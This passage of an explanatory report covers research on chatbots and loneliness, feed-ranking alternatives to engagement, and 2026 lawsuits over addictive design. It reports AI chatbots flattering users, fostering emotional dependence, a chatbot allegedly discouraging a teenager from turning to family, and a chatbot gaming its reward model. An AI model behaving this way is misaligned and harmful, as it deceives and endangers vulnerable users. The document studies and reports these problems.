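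People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Press coverage concentrated on this finding, but this finding doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum.

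Loneliness and heavier use can have the same cause, and knowing how lonely someone was on the first day doesn't help to separate them. If a woman's closest friend moved away in the second week, for example, she might become lonelier, see fewer people and spend some of her empty evenings talking to ChatGPT. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, which is a hint of this in the data. The link between heavier use and a fall in socialising was stronger, but its correlation of −0.22 corresponds to less than 5% of the variation between people.

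The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the season could have caused either change. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Phang called the results "correlations from a preliminary study".

### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

A French trial came closer to testing the effect of use itself. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part. Those assigned to the conversations enjoyed them, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control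 group and had more depressive feelings. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is the best evidence so far that talking to AI about personal matters can increase loneliness. But a trial of that size can detect very small changes, so the harm may be small. The trial also doesn't show that the AI's replies caused it. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination, and being told to write about one's life in a diary every day might do the same. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since personal topics were slightly worse for emotional health than politics and the model's warmth made no difference.

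A University of British Columbia trial did include a journal. According to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% among those who used the chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal.

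Other studies found a benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), led by Julian De Freitas, who also led the audit of farewells, found that people were less lonely after using a companion chatbot for a week. Loneliness fell slightly more for people who sent more messages, the opposite of the pattern that the OpenAI and MIT trial found for time spent. In another of the paper's experiments, a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two further studies that found reductions similar to those from human contact, though it classes them as observational.

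These findings can be compatible with the French result. A person can feel less lonely after a conversation and still be no better off at the end of the month, as happened with mood in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The effect also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A chatbot may help someone who would otherwise sit alone, but do harm if it replaces dinner with a friend.

Older people living alone could plausibly benefit from chatbots. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. There is much less evidence from randomised trials. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 people in total and finds no significant reduction in loneliness. The margin of error is wide enough to include either a large benefit or a large harm.

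Some evidence also suggests that companion chatbots are not especially habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). At a follow-up four weeks later, 40 of 65 people in the word-game group had kept playing, while 14 of 65 in the chatbot group had kept chatting. People who report sadness or an interest in companionship may therefore not go on to use chatbots much.

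### From paid sessions to free use

That follow-up measured whether people come back when nobody pays them to, which Kirk and colleagues' trial could not do. The trial's participants were allowed to miss only one session a week. In an ordinary app, bored or irritated users would have left, and captivated ones could have talked late into the night. Paid sessions prevent both, so studies that use them can show how a given dose affects a typical adult, but not how many people would choose a much larger dose.

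Participants also spent only 100 to 200 minutes with the chatbots over the month, in twenty conversations of five to ten minutes. A Character.AI user averaging the reported 75 minutes a day would pass that total within three days. The trial excluded children and probably included relatively few of the isolated or unwell people for whom attachment might matter most. Phang and colleagues add that assigning topics and voices probably reduces emotional use, since people usually seek it out voluntarily.

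Studies of free use include these people but lack random assignment. Research described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) found lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions, but the lower wellbeing could as easily have led to their use as resulted from it. *Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for about a year, far longer than any of the trials, but only 37% answered the second survey. About a quarter of those who did had stopped using chatbots altogether.

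## Feeds and chatbots built for goals other than engagement

Companies can rank a feed by any score they can estimate and train a chatbot on any judgement they can collect. Since 2023, researchers have tested several alternatives to engagement-based ranking on real users' feeds. Some made people slightly less hostile to their political opponents. Time spent rose in some cases and fell in others. Proposals for chatbots are similar, but the evidence for them is more indirect.

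### Ranking by what people say they want

The simplest alternative is to ask people which posts they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and rated what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

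The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
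| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets among them less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Similarly, in a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook users engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

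Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, and made the feed from the top ten. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. For example, a Democrat would have seen fewer tweets by Republicans attacking Democrats, but about as many by Democrats attacking Republicans.

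Breaking ties differently largely fixed this. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they put the less hostile tweet first instead, hostility towards the other side fell sharply and people did not see more of their own side. But nobody scrolled through either version, so the study can't show how long people would have used them. It also had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them.

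### Favouring posts that both sides value

Bridging-based ranking deals with the same problem by favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X uses it to decide which notes to show in Community Notes, a feature in which users write notes adding context to other people's posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a simple version on whole posts. A language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The lower of the two ratings became the post's score:

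bridging score = min(Democrats' rating, Republicans' rating)

With invented ratings, three posts come out like this:

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about how stupid Republican voters are | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Republican senator charged with fraud | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| How to claim a new benefit for veterans | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

A feed ranked by a Democrat's predicted engagement would put the joke and the fraud story first. Ranking by the average would put the fraud story first, because strong approval from one side makes up for dislike from the other. The bridging score puts the veterans' benefit first, and only that item reaches the researchers' minimum of 3.

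A weakness of the score is that it measures only whether both sides would welcome a post. The fraud story therefore scores much like the joke, even though the story may be accurate and important.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked real feeds

Researchers can use a browser extension to change what people see on a platform without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one on X for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. For one group, the extension moved posts with at least four of these traits far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%.

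These people ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, than a comparison group with an unaltered feed, though the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the 2.1 points to about three years of change in American attitudes. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more such posts became 2.5 points colder.

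Time spent on X did not change significantly. People with the calmer feed liked 4.2% of posts and reshared 0.46%, while the comparison group liked 5.0% and reshared 0.74%. With 727 people in the experiment, these differences could be due to chance, but a company would worry about them if they were real.

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they gave people using Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. They analysed data from 9,386 participants. The table gives the change in polarisation (in standard deviations) and in minutes per day spent on each platform. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

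| Change to the feed | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| News added from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that have a high bridging score | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

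All five reduced polarisation on average, but chance could easily explain three of the reductions. The bridging score from the example had the smallest effect, and people who got it spent about 17% less time on X. This was one test of one version, and the researchers had not systematically compared the language model's ratings with ratings by real Democrats and Republicans.

The paper's best-known figures for time spent, a fall of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and a rise of 0.32 minutes on X, are supposedly averages across all five feeds. But they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the first two feeds combined, which looks like an error, so the separate results are safer to use.

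The team calls the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive. The effects are small in minutes, but participants averaged under six minutes a day on Facebook, so losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of about 7%. For comparison, Meta thought a 1% gain in Reels watch time was worth announcing to investors. On X, the first feed in the table raised time spent by about 16%, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the team doesn't know why. The extension worked only on computers, so some of these changes could be people switching to or from their phones.

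Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall with the new feeds, mainly those who got added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Their wellbeing didn't change. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would adapt to it. Such adaptation is plausible, given how European parties said they had responded to Facebook's 2018 change, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test this effect.

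A third experiment did find that people enjoyed a feed not built for engagement more. The research team included Brady and Finkel, the psychologists who warned about advertising in ChatGPT. The team gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one made the most extreme users less prominent. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also saw less toxic content.

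It is unclear how much of the fall in toxicity came from making extreme users less prominent. Kellogg Insight reports that the algorithm made no judgements about content, but Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If so, some of the fall came from demoting toxic posts directly.

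### Judging a feed by its long-term value

These experiments each tested particular changes to a feed, but Moehring and colleagues propose judging everything a company changes over a year. The company would freeze the feed for a random group of users, called a holdout group, for at least 12 months while everyone else got the updates. It would compare how many people in each group still used the app, what they said about it in surveys, and how they scored on measures of harm such as poor wellbeing. The company would publish the results, and an outside auditor would check them. Changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as those that reduce suicidal thoughts, could go to both groups.

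Suppose a year of updates raises use from 50 to 54 minutes a day, while the share of people who call that time well spent falls from 60% to 52%. Each update may have looked harmless in its own two-week test, but the yearly comparison would show their combined effect. The company wouldn't have to disclose the individual updates, which it may want to hide from competitors.

The auditor matters because a company could make its updates look good by neglecting the frozen feed, for instance by not retraining its models on new posts. Even an honest comparison only shows whether the feed is better than it was a year ago, so if last year's feed kept people watching things they didn't value, a slightly less bad one would pass. Retention alone would also be a poor test, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people keep coming back to a feed that has become much worse for them, so most of the useful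 information would have to come from the surveys.

Companies have tried parts of this. Meta kept some users free of ads for years, and Twitter kept some on an unpersonalised feed. Both shared results. But most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than three months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a follow-up to *Better Feeds*. It also found that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement, so a team that improves satisfaction but reduces clicks may miss its targets. Pinterest is a partial exception because it surveys people about whether its recommendations are inspiring and relevant, and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch.

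### Asking chatbot users later

A chatbot developer could also ask people to rate a reply once they know how things turned out. The man who wanted to put his savings into a cereal café might at first rate flattery 9 out of 10 and honest advice 6. A year later, with the café closed, he might rate them 2 and 9. Training a reward model on his later ratings instead of his first would make it favour honesty over flattery.

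The dating app Hinge already collects delayed judgements of this kind. It uses its "We Met" feature to ask people how their dates went, and it learns more from their answers than from whether they kept swiping. But a date is a clear event to ask about. Someone who has exchanged 400 messages with a chatbot about her marriage can say a month later whether she feels better, but not which replies helped. The wait is also a problem for companies that update their models every few weeks, and Chai found even 30 days too slow.

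Users don't recognize every kind of harm, even after a delay. Williams and colleagues' model learned even from filtered training data to give false warnings about the weather. Someone who stayed at home because of such a warning might still be grateful for it a year later.

### Testing for dependence before launch

Another proposal is to test whether a new chatbot makes people dependent before releasing it. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its safety tests, but scoring a model's replies can't show how attached people become after a month of use. Measuring that requires a trial with people, which could follow the design of Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold models. A company could randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version for four weeks, then measure whether they want it more while enjoying it less.

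In Kirk's study, warm models produced one extra case of that pattern for every 23 people, a difference of about 4 percentage points on a base of just over 20%. A company running such a trial would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Two versions of a commercial chatbot would probably differ less than Kirk's warm and cold models did, and detecting half the difference takes about four times as many people, or 6,000 per group. OpenAI could easily recruit that many from its billion users, while a start-up might struggle to. Either company would also have to decide in advance how much extra dependence would stop the launch, or it could explain away a bad result.

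*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), whose lead author also led that trial, sets a broader goal than avoiding dependence. Under this goal, a relationship with an AI should support a person's autonomy, competence and connection with others, with allowance for how the relationship may change what the person wants. These aims can conflict. A chatbot that drafts a shy man's messages to his friends may bring him closer to them but leave him less able to write to them himself. The paper calls for studies of real people in natural settings and better theory about when an AI is influencing someone, but it doesn't yet give developers a score to train on.

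### Surveys are scarce and can be gamed

All these proposals rely on people's answers, and companies have far fewer answers than clicks. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, or about 1,100 a week. If X asked each of them about one post a week and a tenth of them replied, it would get one answer for every 11,000 posts viewed. Asking more often annoys people, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. People who have already left the app in frustration don't reply.

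Platforms get around this by training a model on the answers they have to predict everyone else's. The prediction is also a proxy, and can go wrong as other proxies do. Meta's chatbot once learned to write replies that its reward model scored highly but that users engaged with less. A feed trained on predicted survey answers could likewise come to favour posts that merely look worthwhile, such as a documentary that people approve of but skip. Creators would have a reason to make such posts, and a company that publishes its survey results could inflate them by asking people just after they have seen something they enjoyed. Companies can also misapply honest answers, as when Facebook based its 2018 weights partly on a survey about meaningful interactions and ended up rewarding arguments.

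### Losing users to rivals

A company may reasonably fear losing users if it gives up engagement as a goal. Stray says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who keep returning to a product for years are probably getting something out of it. People also used Facebook less when researchers gave them a nearly chronological feed in 2020.

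A platform that moves users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one may lose less engagement than it gained from the algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised use of X by 0.14 standard deviations on an index of engagement. Switching away from it lowered use by only 0.06, which could be due to chance, possibly because people keep following accounts the algorithm showed them. But Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, so the study doesn't show how many would have stayed by choice.

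The risk also depends on how a company makes money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds the most promising new designs on platforms that don't rely on ordinary advertising. Hinge, which calls itself "designed to be deleted", can charge people for help finding a partner even though success means losing them as customers.

Letting people choose a feed without leaving the network would remove some of the pressure. On Bluesky, users can switch feeds and keep the same friends and followers, so a rival feed can win them over by being better for them. Members of Stray's team are building open-source software called GreenEarth to offer feeds like theirs on Bluesky. Larger platforms have less reason to allow rival feeds. Jason Burton, who led another experiment with alternative rankings, suggests in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and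 less polarized beliefs* that regulation may be needed to make them change.

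## Lawsuits by families and US states over addictive design

In August 2026 Meta agreed to cut American teenagers off from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day unless a parent decides otherwise. It did so to settle a lawsuit in which states accused it of "addictive design", the legal term for product features that allegedly cause compulsive use. Families and states are making much the same claims against chatbot companies, but those are at an earlier stage.

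| Case | Stage | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and Google | Verdict in March 2026, appeals planned | Both companies were negligent in their designs and failed to warn users |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Verdict in March 2026, judge's ruling in August | Meta broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance |
| Other states v. Meta | Settled in August 2026, during trial | No verdict |
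| Garcia v. Character.AI | Settled in January 2026 | No verdict, though a judge had let most claims proceed |
| Raine and other families v. OpenAI | Filed from August 2025 | The claims rest on allegation |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Filed in June and October 2026 | The claims rest on allegation |

### Suing over the design instead of the posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of dieting videos, she generally can't sue Instagram for hosting them. The First Amendment also protects the people who made the videos and, to some extent, the company's choice of which ones to show.

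Plaintiffs therefore sue over what the company itself built, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and late-night notifications. A notification can wake a child at 2 a.m. whatever the post is about. States also sue over the company's own statements about safety, which Section 230 doesn't cover either. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) describes its case against Meta this way.

Someone who sues over an injury can argue that the product's design was defective. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company didn't take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they must show that the product was unsafe, however careful the company was. In California, they can do this by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, taking into account the cost of a safer design.

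A plaintiff can also argue that the company failed to warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that users wouldn't have recognised. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the fault was a "substantial factor" in the injury, though it doesn't have to be the only cause.

States mostly rely on consumer protection laws, which require them to show that the company misled people or treated them unfairly. They usually don't have to prove that a particular child was harmed.

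A jury can ask what difference a feed's endlessness made, even though the feed's design can't be separated from its content. An endless feed of blank posts would hook no one, but people would spend less time watching the same videos in a feed that stopped after ten than in an endless one.

Ranking is harder to fit into the theory, because all a ranking model does is choose content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's use of its own content standards to compile a feed as protected expression. The Court left open whether that protection extends to feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. A feed ranked only by predicted engagement would be close to that case.

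### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. brought the first social media addiction case to reach a US jury. She said the attention-grabbing designs of YouTube and Instagram had addicted her at a young age. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, had been negligent in designing their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that the jury also found that both companies had acted with malice. That finding allowed the jury to add another $3 million in punitive damages. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

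Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict on 9 June. She had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, and she ruled that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices. She wrote that the evidence showed Instagram's features had harmed the woman "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

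Meta called the theory an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment, and said it expected to win on appeal. Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* also quotes Meta as saying that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google also planned to appeal, and says YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media.

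That is a reasonable point about teenagers in general, but the jury had to decide only whether the apps were a substantial factor in one woman's injuries. An app could seriously harm her and have little effect on the average user. For the same reason, the verdict is weak evidence of how many young people these apps harm. When Allcott and colleagues paid adults to use social media less, their average wellbeing improved only slightly.

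Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, but more than 2,200 plaintiffs make similar claims in the federal litigation alone, and the same award for each would cost over $13 billion. Actual awards would vary widely, and many plaintiffs may lose.

### New Mexico's two trials

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ruled against Meta in a case brought by New Mexico. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about child safety, including the risk of sexual exploitation, so the award isn't a measure of harm from addictive design alone.

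Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second part of the case without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is a legal wrong against a whole community. States have made the same claim against polluters and opioid makers. Biedscheid agreed with the state in August and, according to Gizmodo's *Meta officially ruled a public nuisance*, called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing factor" to the state's youth mental health crisis, while noting that Meta was not alone in this.

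This finding is broader than the one in Los Angeles because it concerns young people across the state. It is also harder to support scientifically, since much else in teenagers' lives has changed over the same years.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm, which brought the total to $942 million. Meta must also make changes for five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use, fewer notifications and safeguards for its AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*.

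### Meta's settlement with 48 states

In October 2023 a group of states sued Meta in federal court in California. The states alleged that Meta used its apps "to entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the claims. She ruled that the facts about deception and harmful design were in dispute and needed a trial (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

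Meta appealed on Section 230 grounds to stop the trial, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal on 10 August. The trial opened on 18 August with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. The states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta settled on 26 August, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

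Meta's settlement with US states covers every state except New Mexico, which had already won its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms were too lenient (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states*). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Individuals and school districts can still sue the company.

Published totals for what Meta could pay range from $17 billion to $18 billion, mainly because only some include Texas. The multistate agreement is worth at most $17.2 billion, as calculated in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Texas made a separate deal for up to $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

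Meta will pay in instalments over ten years, up to about $1.8 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so the maximum annual payment equals roughly two and a half days of revenue at that rate. About $5.3 billion of the total depends on competitors accepting similar obligations.

The design changes apply to users under 18:

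| Feature | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Block Facebook and Instagram after a combined two hours |
| Night | Block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Turn off most of them overnight and in school hours |
| Prompts | Interrupt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows, and ask again every 90 days |
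| Autoplay | Let teenagers turn it off, and let parents keep it off |
| Likes | Hide the counts by default |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. Messages don't count towards the limit, nor do videos of at least 22 minutes, but Meta may not suggest switching to either when the time runs out. Teenagers can't get around the limit by opening a second account if Meta's systems link both to the same person.

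These measures are stronger than the voluntary limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but the teenagers they apply to may not want them. The prompts resemble the break that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest as a way to find out which users would rather stop. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how they work, with separate data for teenagers who average over 60 minutes a day and those who average over 90. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the prompts and the feed option, so it is too early to tell how much the measures reduce use.

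The settlement does much less about ranking. Katharina Kopp objects in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the settlement leaves Meta's advertising business untouched. Meta can still rank a teenager's feed by predicted engagement unless the teenager or a parent chooses the chronological one. Meta gains little from making the feed more compelling for a teenager who already uses the apps for two hours a day, but it still gains if a more compelling feed takes another teenager from 50 minutes to 70.

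Teenagers can also move to another app. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar rules, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The agreement also allows for new competitors, but it excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots, so it does not cover a teenager who reaches the Instagram limit and then opens a companion app.

Calvert also notes the criticism that some of these changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature required them. A company can agree to terms that a government couldn't impose, and because Meta settled, no court had to decide which of these changes a legislature could require.

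### Character.AI and the death of a 14-year-old

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had designed its characters to seem like real people and draw children into intense relationships, and had released them without adequate safeguards or warnings. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

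Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write and users' right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She said she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also ruled that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The ruling let Garcia try to prove her claims, but it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death.

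Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so this case will leave the question unresolved. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. In their complaint, they also say OpenAI built GPT-4o with features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", including memory, humanlike empathy, sycophancy and persistence in continuing conversations.

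OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer to the court that November, it said he had misused the product and got around its safeguards, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still make things worse in other replies. When the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A design that prolongs conversations could therefore cause harm in a second way, by keeping people talking to the chatbot when its safeguards are weakest.

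Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update of April 2025, so his parents' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

### Nine states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

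On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the filings do not represent eight independent investigations. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out, whereas the suits against Meta had broad support from both parties.

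The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. They say it gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI made it overly agreeable and made it seem compassionate so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

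Engagement is only part of these cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes claims about children's data, poor tax advice and AI agents that act against their users' intentions. A state could therefore win without proving anything about engagement.

OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, but that its protections for young people are better than those of many other AI products. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to users' ages. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also said it wants policies that apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

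### When the company's own model writes the words

The states repeat many of the arguments made against Meta, alleging that a company knew of risks, reassured parents and took data from children. Sycophancy is now the feature that allegedly keeps people from leaving, as endless scrolling was in the earlier cases.

Section 230 should help a chatbot company much less, because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies. Under the law, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that its model recombines text written by other people and responds to what the user typed. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

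Free speech may become a bigger obstacle in chatbot cases, though. Kuhl could tell a jury to ignore what the plaintiff had watched and consider only how Instagram worked, but a jury can hardly judge whether a chatbot is too agreeable without reading what it wrote. Conway's ruling left open whether that text is protected speech. If higher courts decide that it is, families may have to focus on features they can describe without quoting it, such as missing age checks, unprompted messages or unlimited sessions.

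Cause is in some ways easier to investigate with chatbots than with feeds. A feed leaves a record of a thousand videos, any of which might or might not have mattered, whereas a chat log shows what the person confided and exactly how the chatbot replied. But the log also shows the problems the person already had, and it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The Belgian case involving Chai left the same doubt.

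The link to engagement also varies by company. Chai openly trained its chatbots for longer conversations, but OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent. The states would therefore need internal evidence against OpenAI, such as records of how it chose between versions of its models. Employees' accounts of the April 2025 update suggest that such records may exist. A family suing over a defect doesn't strictly need them, since the company's motive doesn't affect whether its product is unsafe, but proof that OpenAI knowingly sacrificed safety to bring users back would help a claim for punitive damages.

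The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. These may be harder to enforce than Meta's because an order to make a chatbot less sycophantic would need an agreed test, whereas an auditor can check whether Instagram locks at midnight. Existing tests can be as fragile as Huang and colleagues' measure of engagement hooks.

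## Laws and bills against engagement-seeking features

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills meant to protect children online. One stops social media companies from offering under-16s features such as endless scrolling, and another limits how long children can talk to chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Unlike most lawsuits by families, a statute can apply before anyone has been hurt, but legislators must define in advance what companies may not build.

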